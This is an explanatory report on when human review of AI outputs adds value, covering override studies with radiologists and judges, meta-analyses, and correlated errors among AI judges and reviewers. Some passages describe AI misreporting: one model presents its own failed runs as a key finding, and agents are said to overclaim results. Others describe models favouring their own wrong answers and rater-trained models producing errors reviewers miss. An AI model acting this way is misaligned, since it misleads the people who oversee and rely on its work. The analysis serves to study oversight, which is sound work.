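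Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who notices a faint shadow puts this patient's chance at 30%. The AI's estimate is 40%, which implies odds six times those of a typical patient. If the AI found something unrelated to the shadow, the radiologist should go up to 72%. But if the AI only reacted to the same shadow, the radiologist has learned nothing and should stay at 30%. The fitted model predicts that the radiologist will say 43% in both cases, which is too low in the first and too high in the second.

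This also explains how a helpful AI can produce no average gain. The researchers grouped the radiologists' assessments by how ignoring the overlap would affect them.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in average error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the radiologist the right way, but not too far | 25% | −0.095 |
| Moves the radiologist the right way, perhaps too far | 52% | +0.032 |
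| Moves the radiologist the wrong way | 23% | +0.042 |

Error here is the distance between the radiologist's stated probability and the correct answer, which is 0 or 1. The gains and losses almost cancel out when weighted by their shares.

About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI, but neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted which ones would. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2026 replication by Daniel Martin, which found that radiologists who judged their own accuracy more realistically gained more. This fits the 1,000-case example in the previous section, where overrides helped only because the human knew when to feel certain.

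Given how these radiologists behaved, the best policy was to leave some cases to the AI and others to a radiologist who did not see its prediction. For one common finding, even when the researchers weighted missed diagnoses very heavily, the policy involved a radiologist in only 51% of cases, usually without showing them the AI's prediction. Pranav Rajpurkar, who co-wrote the study, and the physician Eric Topol have since argued for a clear separation of roles between AI and radiologists, according to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025).

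Two of the same researchers later tested this kind of division on a different task. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true or false, with help from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Participants again moved too little towards the AI's answer, this time because they were overconfident in their own information, although they gave the AI about the right amount of credit. The best policy was to let the AI decide when it was confident and pass the other statements to a person. Showing that person the AI's estimate made almost no further difference.

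The researchers then estimated what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o. The best policy would send far fewer statements to people, though still a substantial share, and would be only negligibly more accurate than leaving everything to the AI. The estimate assumes that people would respond to a given probability the same way whichever of the two models produced it. It also concerns laypeople who had no private information, such as a patient history. An expert with such information may keep an advantage for longer.

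### When the AI starts to fail

A reviewer who has learned how far to trust an AI may trust it too much if it gets worse. Doctors have long had trouble dealing with wrong advice from computers. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study in which experienced physicians failed to overrule a computer's wrong advice on mammograms in 33–48% of cases. In a 2003 study of heart tracings, physicians who received occasional wrong advice did far worse than they had without any advice.

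*A human in the loop is not a control*, a blog post (Neely, 2026), describes a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. In the study, 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI whose accuracy the researchers deliberately lowered in steps from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) mentioned without prompting that the AI had got worse. When the researchers asked directly, the figure rose to 37.5%.

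In the final stage the AI was always wrong, so a physician who trusted it blindly would have gotten every answer wrong. The physicians rejected its advice and found the correct answer about 58% of the time. Neely gives no figure for physicians working alone, so it is unclear how many of the errors in the other 42% or so the AI caused and how many the physicians would have made anyway. The final stage was also unusually hard, because the researchers deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual display.

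The study also tested a popular remedy, having reviewers form their own view before seeing the AI's answer. This is meant to make a physician harder to sway. According to Neely, it did not improve performance. In the final stage, physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With only 48 participants, 38% of them still in training, part of that gap may be chance. The result suggests that judging first is not a reliable safeguard, but it is weaker evidence that judging first does harm.

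Other evidence fits this reading. In one part of the radiology experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues found no sign that the order affected the quality of diagnoses, though they did not randomise the order in that part. The clinicians studied by Campagner and colleagues also answered before seeing the AI's advice, and still made more bad overrides than good ones when the AI was more accurate.

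A hospital may still have a good reason to ask for the doctor's judgment before showing the AI's answer. Once the doctor has seen that answer, nobody can tell what the doctor would have said without it. If the hospital records the doctor's judgment first, it can measure how often the doctor is right when the AI is wrong, and so learn whether the doctor has anything to add.

### What the averages can show

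*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) averages 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a follow-up by the same researchers, covers only generative AI and uses AI agents to find new studies and extract the numbers. Both measure differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two average scores by the typical spread of scores within a group.

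| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| 95% confidence interval for the second comparison | −0.39 to −0.07 | −0.52 to −0.18 |
| Number of results in the second comparison | 370 | 171 |

People usually do better with an AI than without one, but the pair usually does worse than whichever of them is better alone. The two analyses share almost no studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. But the AI agents used in the newer one may have misread papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the earlier analysis found no overall gain or loss among studies from 2022–23. This could have meant that the losses were fading, but the 2026 figures show no sign of that.

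The 2024 average combines opposite results. The pair beat both the human and the AI when the human was better alone (g = +0.46), but did worse than the AI when the AI was better alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same design for different tasks. In classifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review works worst where the AI is more accurate, which is the situation the argument from private information is meant to address.

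The people in these experiments may still have known things the AI didn't, because the averages measure only what people did with their information. In the 1,000-case example, the same knowledge produced either a large loss or a gain, depending on when the human overrode the AI. The radiologists are a real case of this. Their average gain from the AI was zero, although a simple formula could have combined their judgments with the AI's and done better than either alone.

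Many of the experiments also gave people no private information. The participants who judged hotel reviews and birds saw the same material as the AI, and some studies recruited online workers or students instead of experts. A loss in such an experiment is weak evidence about how a doctor who has questioned the patient would do.

The comparison makes losses look slightly larger than they are, because each experiment compares the human-AI pair with whichever of the two scored higher alone, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to be partly due to luck. An average also doesn't describe any particular workplace. In the 2024 analysis, an estimated 98% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments. In the bail study, the average loss was 2.4 points, but a few judges seem to have done better than the algorithm.

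Defenders of human review can make the opposite mistake of treating evidence that experts have private information as a defence of overrides. All 62 judges received the same kind of report, and the information in it helped some of them and misled most. Overrides are worthwhile only if they meet the break-even condition. Rejecting the null hypothesis in ExpertTest doesn't show that they do, and neither does a persuasive story about a blood thinner.

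A court would have trouble letting only its best judges override the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to show how well each one performs, even with about 600 cases per judge. A court could therefore be fairly confident that a few judges override well without knowing which ones. It could more easily restrict the grounds for an override, for example by telling judges to disregard an out-of-state address, or give judges regular feedback on the people they release.

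Another option is to give the person and the AI different parts of the task. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a human made the final choice after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task in advance. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better relative to the stronger partner than pairs that did not. Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. The finding is consistent with having a nurse ask about medication while a score determines who is admitted, but none of these studies tested that arrangement.

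## Reviewing the outputs of frontier AI: which assumptions still hold

Most of the experts in those studies reviewed a system that turned a fixed set of inputs into a score or a probability. Frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models, produce code, documents and actions, and can gather information as they work. Here, Y is whether the output contains a serious error, and Ŷ is the reviewer's decision to approve, correct or reject it. Alur and colleagues developed their argument with scoring systems in mind, and some of its assumptions fail for frontier models.

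### Where people review frontier AI

Software is the best-documented case. Engineers at Anthropic now mostly direct and review code instead of typing it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' changes in 2024 would need eight hours a day to keep up at the same pace, and Anthropic reports that human code review has become a bottleneck.

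Claude now also does part of the code review, checking every proposed change for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. Anthropic ran this automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Engineers had missed all of those bugs, so automated review can catch some mistakes that people miss. The test can't establish whether people or the automated reviewer catch more bugs overall, because the sample excluded every bug that people did catch.

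The report does not give the rate at which human reviewers reject or rewrite Claude's changes. The closest figure is the share of coding sessions in which another Claude model judged that Claude clearly succeeded without needing corrections. For the most open-ended tasks, this share reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. An approval rate would be hard to interpret anyway, since reviewers might approve 98% of changes because the code is excellent or because they barely read it.

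People also review research. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that people are better, for now, at choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. The company also took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a detour and had its models suggest a next step. A Claude judge that was given the outcome of the session rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's next step 64% of the time. Where the researcher's step was already strong, the judge rated the models' suggestions better only about 20% of the time.

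In mathematics, software can do much of the checking. In November 2026, Anthropic posted a Claude model's proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step, and Anthropic released it before any mathematician had checked it (Linford, 2026, *Claude claims a math proof as AI agents reshape research*). OpenAI asked physicists to look at its AI's proof about Yang-Mills theory, which underlies particle physics. They affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof remained unreleased (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Once a computer has verified the steps, a person's main remaining job is to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

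Experiments are harder to check than proofs, though AI can help when they are easy to rerun. In *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, Maier (2026) describes a twelve-week project in which AI agents wrote studies and reviewed each other's work. The agents checked work reliably when they ran the code. But a result can be correct and still much less important than its author suggests. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to discover a new training technique as good as one from a recent human paper. The agents' best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, and Owen and Bye warn in their subtitle that AI "will claim otherwise."

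Agents' actions may also need approval. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists filling in online forms, updating customer records and installing software among the tasks the model can do. A company could require a person to approve each action, but OpenAI also presents the model's better understanding of what users want as a reason to delegate more and trust its judgment.

Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, studies the rules of the New York courts, where a judge may now require anyone filing an AI-assisted document to review it carefully and make sure it contains no invented cases. Judges may use AI to draft, but not to make decisions. Doctors likewise check clinical notes that AI has drafted.

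### The AI can ask questions too

For the Glasgow-Blatchford score, X is the nine patient characteristics it uses. For an AI agent, X could mean everything the agent read, everything it could have looked up, or everything it could have learned by asking. What counts as the expert's private information depends on which definition we choose.

An engineer might reject an AI agent's change because it would break a billing program that runs on the first of each month. If the schedule is in a file that the agent never opened, the engineer has corrected a real mistake, but the agent could have avoided it by searching better. If only the engineer knows the schedule, the agent could still have asked. The case for keeping the engineer as a reviewer is strongest for facts that the agent could not have obtained by searching or asking.

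Microsoft's diagnostic study shows how this can shrink an expert's private information. The system, MAI-DxO, coordinates several AI agents that question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis as a panel of doctors would. In results published in *Science* in October 2026, it correctly diagnosed 83% of complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

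The emergency doctor in the earlier example learned about the blood thinner by asking about medication. An AI that asks the same question gets the same answer, so this information moves from U to X without anyone adding a box to a form. This also weakens the worry that nobody will look for such facts once doctors no longer make the decision.

The study does not show what a doctor at the bedside would add, because the cases were simulated and neither the doctors nor the AI could notice that a patient looked pale or seemed to be hiding something. Sizov (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, points out that the comparison did not include the specialists or teams who usually handle cases this hard. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that the simulation did not establish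 effects on patients and that a hospital study is planned.

We can use the percentages to calculate how selective a doctor with the physicians' average accuracy would have to be when overruling the AI on the same complex cases. The AI is wrong in 17% of them, so the opportunity is at most 17%. Even if the doctor is right in all of those, both are right in only 19% of all cases, which leaves a risk of 64%. With equal stakes and free review, the doctor would have to take opportunities at more than 3.8 times the rate at which risks turned into bad overrides. On the emergency cases, the ratio would have to be at least 2.7. Both numbers would be higher if the doctor and the AI shared more mistakes. In the four clinical data sets described earlier where the AI was more accurate, the best ratio that clinicians achieved was 1.45.

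Private information is also harder to test for when X is large and changing. ExpertTest compares pairs of cases with the same features, but no two legal briefs or code changes have the same X. A company could instead pair outputs for which the AI reported the same confidence. Passing the test would then show that reviewers knew something the AI's confidence did not reflect, but the AI might have had the same information and used it badly.

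### Late outcomes and complicated verdicts

The hospital study could record each patient's outcome after 30 days. The time it takes to find out whether an AI output was good varies widely. The proof checker Lean checks a proof almost at once, while a software bug may take months to cause trouble. A poor choice of research project may never come to light, because nobody tries the better one.

People sometimes substitute a score for the outcome they care about. In one project that Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways to let a weaker model supervise a stronger one. Researchers chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The score was the share of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's potential that a method recovered. Two human researchers recovered about 23% in a week, while the agents recovered 97%. But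 the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that companies deploy, which a reviewer who looked only at the score would have missed.

Rejecting an output can also hide its outcome, much as jailing defendants hides what they would have done if released. If an engineer rejects a code change, the company doesn't see whether it would have caused an outage. But the company can run the change in a test copy of its system, while a court has no comparable way to test what a jailed defendant would have done. The company can also show several reviewers the same change, with and without a known bug. Some causal questions that we can't settle from records of doctors' and judges' decisions are therefore easier to answer for AI outputs, at least when the test environment resembles real use.

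A reviewer's verdict is also rarely a single prediction. The emergency doctor either admits a patient or does not, but an editor may accept most of an AI-written report, correct two figures and ask for a new conclusion. Even a reviewer who simply approves the output may have read every line or only checked that the automatic tests passed.

Institutions can deal with this by asking reviewers for a separate verdict on each claim or requirement, which would give them many predictions to compare with outcomes. However, 20 verdicts on one report are much weaker evidence than one verdict on each of 20 reports, because a reviewer who spots a misunderstanding that runs through the whole report may get all 20 right.

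### Models that keep changing

The hospital could pool four years of patients because the formula for the score stayed the same, but frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI, a research group, tests them on tasks from its own staff's work and grades them by the standard it sets for employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led, meeting an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch had tested their successors by 17 November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. If the two rounds are comparable, people reviewing Claude's work had only about half as many failures to find as a month earlier, while the number for the OpenAI model was about the same.

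This makes it hard to collect the joint records that would show when to trust a reviewer. If a company reviews 100 outputs a week and 2% of them are opportunities, it will have seen only about 12 after six weeks, and by then it may be using a new model. Older records are still useful if the reviewer's advantage doesn't depend on the model's ability. A lawyer who knows what settlement a client will accept knows it whichever model writes the draft. But a lawyer whose advantage is spotting invented citations will have less to contribute once the model stops inventing them.

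### Training that rewards approval

Developers train frontier models partly on people's ratings of their outputs, whereas the Glasgow-Blatchford score does not change when doctors agree with it. Such training improves the outputs where the raters can tell good work from bad. But it can also make errors more convincing, because a wrong answer that raters approve gets the same reward as a right one.

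In a made-up example with 1,000 outputs, reviewers catch 80% of the obvious errors and 10% of the convincing ones, and never reject a correct output.

| | Obvious errors | Convincing errors | Errors caught | Errors left after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 45 | 55 |
| Training removes 40 obvious errors | 10 | 50 | 13 | 47 |
| Training also adds 20 convincing errors | 10 | 70 | 15 | 65 |

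In the second row, the model has improved and review has become less useful, because most of the errors that reviewers could catch are gone. In the third row, the model makes 80 errors instead of the 100 it made before training, but more errors get past the reviewers. A company that tracked only the number of errors caught would see it fall from 45 to 15 and might conclude that its AI had become much safer.

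How often training produces the third row is an empirical question, but models can learn what reviewers like. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a survey in which 6,749 scientists rated AI-generated research ideas based on their own papers. Leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists' ratings. A smaller model trained on the ratings did up to 27% better, and agreed with the scientists almost as well as human peer reviewers agree with each other. But the scientists tended to favor ideas that resembled their own, so the smaller model may have learned their biases along with their expertise.

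Reviewers who approve an output for the wrong reasons do more damage if their verdicts become training data, because the next model may then make the same kind of error more often. The emergency doctor's mistake, by contrast, affects one patient.

### Reviewers who are not experts

The original argument is about doctors, judges and other professionals who could do the task themselves, but many people who review AI outputs could not. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. People from every major occupation used it successfully for coding tasks. They typically made most decisions about what to do, while Claude made most decisions about how to do it.

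An accountant who asks AI for a program to sort invoices has private information about invoices that helps in checking whether the program sorts them correctly. The accountant may still be unable to recognise that the program exposes customers' bank details to hackers. People who represent themselves in court may likewise be unable to recognise some of the errors AI makes, but they have to review their AI-assisted filings wherever a New York judge adopts the new rule, even if they used AI because they could not afford a lawyer.

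Experts may also lose touch with work they no longer do. *When AI builds itself* quotes one Anthropic employee who had not written any code for about five months and another who said that on bad days, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." These are only two accounts, but they suggest that a company should not assume that someone who knew its code well last year still does.

### What a reviewer may still know

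Reviewers can still have information that an AI lacks, but much of it could simply be passed on.

The requester's intent is the hardest kind of private information to give the AI in advance. A manager can put most of what they want in the instructions, and the AI can ask about the rest. But people often discover what they want only when they see a draft. A manager who asks for a shorter report may realise only on reading the draft that the client will miss an appendix the AI cut.

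Intent also differs from a fact like the blood thinner because it helps determine what counts as an error. A requester who rejects a draft may be deciding what Y is as well as predicting it. This is a good reason for requesters to look at the work they asked for, but it does not apply to a reviewer who has never spoken to them.

Unwritten local context is easier to pass on. An engineer may know that an important customer still uses an old feature, or that a colleague plans to replace part of the code next week. Either fact takes one sentence to tell the AI. But an engineer knows thousands of such facts and may not think of the relevant one until they see a change that conflicts with it. If the company writes down each fact when it comes up, the AI can use it next time. Review then remains useful mainly for facts that are new or have never come up.

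Epoch's tests suggest that context alone is not enough for a model to match an employee. Each model received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt at each task with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In the November round, none of the six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would.

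The graders caught larger problems as well as small slips. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, the units of text that models process, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. Claude Fable 5.1 made a chart too cluttered to communicate well, even though it had seen many examples of Epoch's graphics. In the November research tasks, Hong found that models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important results.

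The models seem to have had the facts they needed to avoid these mistakes. GPT-6 Astra had set the token budget itself, and Fable 5.1 had the examples. The graders were better at interpreting material that the models also had, and a better model could learn that skill. Epoch has already dropped one basic chart task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

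Epoch's results support human review for now, because an organisation that used these outputs unchecked would have published a false finding about AI models. Asking the models to check their own outputs might not have helped, since Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better human work. But Epoch's staff both set the standard and did the grading, so the scores measure how far the models were from satisfying Epoch, which may differ from how often they made errors that would have mattered to someone else.

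The survey of scientists suggests that experts can pass on some of their tacit skill through their verdicts. Giving models relevant papers or asking them to judge like a scientist produced only marginal gains, while training them on the scientists' ratings worked much better.

Physical observation keeps its value for longer. A nurse may notice that a patient is confused, and a building inspector may smell damp behind a wall. Cameras and sensors can supply some of this, but someone who knows what to look for still has to be there for the rest. That person can report what they observe to the AI without also having to approve its conclusion.

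Reviewers may also remember what happened after a similar output. An engineer who spent a night repairing an outage may recognise a change that would cause it again. The AI can read about the outage if the company wrote a good incident report, but many consequences go unrecorded. For example, a customer annoyed by an automated email may leave without complaining. A reviewer who deals with customers may hear about this, while one who spends all day approving emails probably will not.

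### Errors of omission

Williams divides the mistakes in AI-assisted legal drafting into errors of commission, which appear in the text, and errors of omission, where something is missing from it. A lawyer can find an invented case or a misquoted source, both errors of commission, by checking each citation against a legal database. But if the draft omits a binding precedent, every citation may be correct and the argument may still be worthless. According to Williams, one New York judge considers this a major problem with AI-generated filings, which may omit decisions the court has to follow.

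A reviewer of tax advice could also check every sentence of an answer, find nothing wrong, and miss an important omission. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of AI agents on tax work, includes a client called Anna who moved out of her condo in August 2024. She asked whether selling it in October 2026 or January 2027 would be better for taxes. To qualify for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains, she had to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale. An agent correctly told her that both dates would satisfy this requirement. It did not tell her that she would stop satisfying it around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the tax break if she delayed the sale long enough.

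Williams argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, so reviewing the output cannot be enough even in principle. This is true for a reviewer who knows only what is on the page. But an experienced tax adviser who has seen many sales fall through may notice immediately that the answer has no deadline, and a lawyer who argued the binding precedent last year will notice if it is missing. Private information helps most with this kind of error because the missing fact has to come from the reviewer.

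Omissions may also make up a growing share of the errors that remain. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, writes that the weaknesses of the newest models are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. Training on raters' approval could also increase the share of omissions, since raters are unlikely to penalise an answer for omitting something they have not thought of.

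Omissions also distort the records that institutions use to judge reviewers. If the AI leaves out a precedent and the reviewer approves the draft, the file shows that they agreed and shows no error. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the AI and the human were both wrong in 60. If 20 of those were omissions that nobody discovered, the records would show the AI right 920 times instead of 900, and the human right 770 times instead of 750.

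Checking a random sample of AI-generated documents can show roughly how often they contain a particular error. Williams is therefore too pessimistic in adding that statistical methods do not apply to such documents because a judgment about one does not generalise to others. A law firm could pick 200 AI-written briefs at random and have lawyers research the same questions without seeing the drafts. If they found that 10 of the briefs had missed a binding precedent, the firm could estimate that the AI does this in about 5% of similar briefs, with a plausible range of about 2% to 9%. The firm would not know which of its other briefs had the problem, but it could test its usual reviewers by giving them those 10 briefs, mixed in with sound ones, and counting how many of the missing precedents they noticed.

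## When the reviewer's information comes from the same AI

The experienced tax adviser could notice the missing deadline without the AI's help. Other reviewers know little about an output beyond what an AI tells them. Suppose an engineer has to approve a 2,000-line code change that an AI agent wrote overnight. The engineer has no time to read it all, so they ask the same AI for help.

| What the engineer does | Does anything new about Y enter? |
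|---|---|
| Reads the AI's summary of the change and its explanation of why the change is safe | No |
| Asks a second run of the same model to check the change | No, though the second run may use the existing information better |
| Asks the AI to search for evidence, such as old incident reports, and reads what it finds | Yes, but the AI chose the evidence and now has it too |
| Tries out the changed program, sees a wrong date on an invoice, and asks the AI what it means | Yes, from the engineer |

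All four leave the engineer better informed than before. But the argument from private information requires the engineer to know something about Y (whether the change contains a serious error) that the AI did not know.

### Information that only passes through the AI

Let X be everything the AI had when it finished, including the change itself. In the first two rows of the table, the AI produces what the engineer learns, S, from X and from the randomness with which language models choose their words. That randomness works like a series of dice rolls, which have no connection to whether the change contains an error. If the engineer knows nothing else about the change, the verdict Ŷ depends only on S and on the engineer's own mood or luck. The four quantities form a chain:

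Y → X → S → Ŷ.

Once we know X, the verdict adds no information about Y. This is the conditional independence that ExpertTest uses as its null hypothesis, and here it holds by construction. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) gives the general result, which is standard in information theory, that in a chain of three quantities, all the information one end has about the other comes through the middle. This result didn't apply to the emergency doctor because information about the blood thinner influenced the doctor's verdict without passing through the score. The engineer with only a summary has no such separate information, so a company cannot defend this approval by saying that a person knows something the AI doesn't.

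Most engineers know something beyond what is in the summary. An engineer who reads in the summary that invoices will now go out on the second of the month may remember a customer whose contract requires them on the first. The summary has then helped the engineer use private information, so the original justification for review holds. But that justification rests on the engineer's knowledge of the contract, which helps only if the summary includes the date. An AI that did not identify the date as important may well leave it out.

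### What a second pass can catch

The chain describes what someone could in principle learn from X, and an AI's output captures only part of that. The agent may have opened the right file but overlooked the important line. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) shows that computation can create usable information for an observer with limited computing power. For example, a 200-digit number determines its prime factors, but someone who has only the number cannot use the factors until a computer finds them. Likewise, a second pass over the same files can catch errors made in the first.

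The company doesn't need the engineer for this. It can start the second run automatically and send back any change that fails, much as Anthropic has Claude check every proposed change before it merges. A person who only relays the second run's verdict adds delay, and a person who sometimes overrules it without any other information is guessing.

A second run also tends to repeat the first run's mistakes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six AI models answer questions about medical images and then judge their own answers in a fresh session. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. Even when a model worked through the question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible answer 79.0% of the time.

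Jin and colleagues also gave each model wrong answers from all six models without naming the source. Every model was more likely to accept its own wrong answers, with odds between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high. Restricting the test to wrong answers was a good choice. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), early studies of self-preference mixed bias with real differences in quality, since a model that is better than its rivals should prefer its own work. Better quality can't explain a model's preference for its own wrong answers, or Epoch's finding that models preferred their own output to better human work.

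The models did better when they had a narrower question. In one test, Jin and colleagues took an accepted answer and a rival answer and asked the model to find the smallest visible difference between them, such as which side of the body a shadow is on. In a fresh run, the model then looked for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrongly accepted answers but also rejected 12.1% of the rightly accepted ones. The model got more out of the image without any new information about the patient. All six models were small and freely available, so the rates for frontier models may be quite different.

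Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a broader study that tested 37 models on tasks from Sudoku to social science. Models gained most from checks by a model from another family and least from checking their own answers. The gains shrank as the two models' answers became more alike. One reason may be that newer models already check themselves as they work, which leaves less for an extra check to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of outputs from the Qwen3 family but in only 1–2% of those from the older Llama3 family.

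### What agreement is worth

When the second run approves the change, the engineer will probably feel more confident in it. How much more confident the engineer should be depends on how often the two runs make the same mistakes. Suppose we collect two opinions on each of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and each opinion is right 90% of the time.

| | Errors are independent | Second opinion repeats 80% of the first's errors |
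|---|---|---|
| Both right | 810 | 880 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 80 |
| They disagree | 180 | 40 |
| Share right when they agree | 98.8% | 91.7% |

The first column follows a general formula that Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give for K independent advisers who are each right with probability p. If they all agree, they are right with probability

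1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^K).

Agreement cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 1.2% when errors are independent (first column), but only to 8.3% when they are mostly shared (second column). Disagreement exposes 90 of the first opinion's 100 errors in the first case and only 20 in the second. The engineer cannot tell from one pair of matching verdicts which case applies. If anything, shared errors make the process look more reliable, because the two opinions agree on 96% of the questions instead of 82%.

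Using a model from another company helps less than one might hope, because models from different companies tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two judges were each right 90% of the time and their errors had that correlation, each would make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, and about 60 of those errors would be shared. When the two agreed, they would be right 93.4% of the time.

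Researchers often convert such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

By this formula, the three frontier judges are equivalent to 1.4 independent ones. Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges at judging whether one sentence follows from another. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree, so some of the shared errors may be defensible readings. But the effective number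 was also about two when the task was choosing the better of two responses.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more correlated among more accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Sharing a developer may no longer matter much among frontier models. Hossain and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.42 between frontier judges from different companies and 0.40 between three Gemini models. The correlation between a frontier judge and a small open model was only 0.07, so a weaker judge can be more independent. Adding five small models to a panel of six frontier models doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The panel of GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% alone.

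Judges built on different principles may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a specialised scoring model. The language models repeated nearly all of the specialised model's confident errors.

### Searching for planted errors

Judging a single answer is different from searching a long document, where two reviewers may look in different places. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to nine general-purpose model configurations and two commercial review tools. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 errors, and the worst caught 30. Together the eleven systems caught 93. Running the same model again found no additional errors, so the improvement came from using different systems.

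All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged its absence. If the systems' misses had been unrelated, the eleven systems together would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors. The systems therefore seem to share a weakness, and it involves the kind of error for which the previous section found private information most useful. Litvak expects that a careful human reviewer would have asked about the missing statement, but did not test any human reviewers.

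The study also didn't measure false alarms. The eleven systems made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, and each paper contained ten planted errors. Many of the comments must be duplicates, and some may identify real flaws in the original papers. Someone or something would still have to sort through them, and a reviewer who did this by asking one of the same models would again be in the situation described in the second row of the engineer's table.

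*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared a second opinion from the same model with one from a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and talks, each with five planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of that model found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Other pairings of the same reviews found fewer errors, but every mixed pair found at least as many as the best same-model pair. Two sessions of the same model shared 52–62% of their findings, compared with 37–46% for sessions of different models.

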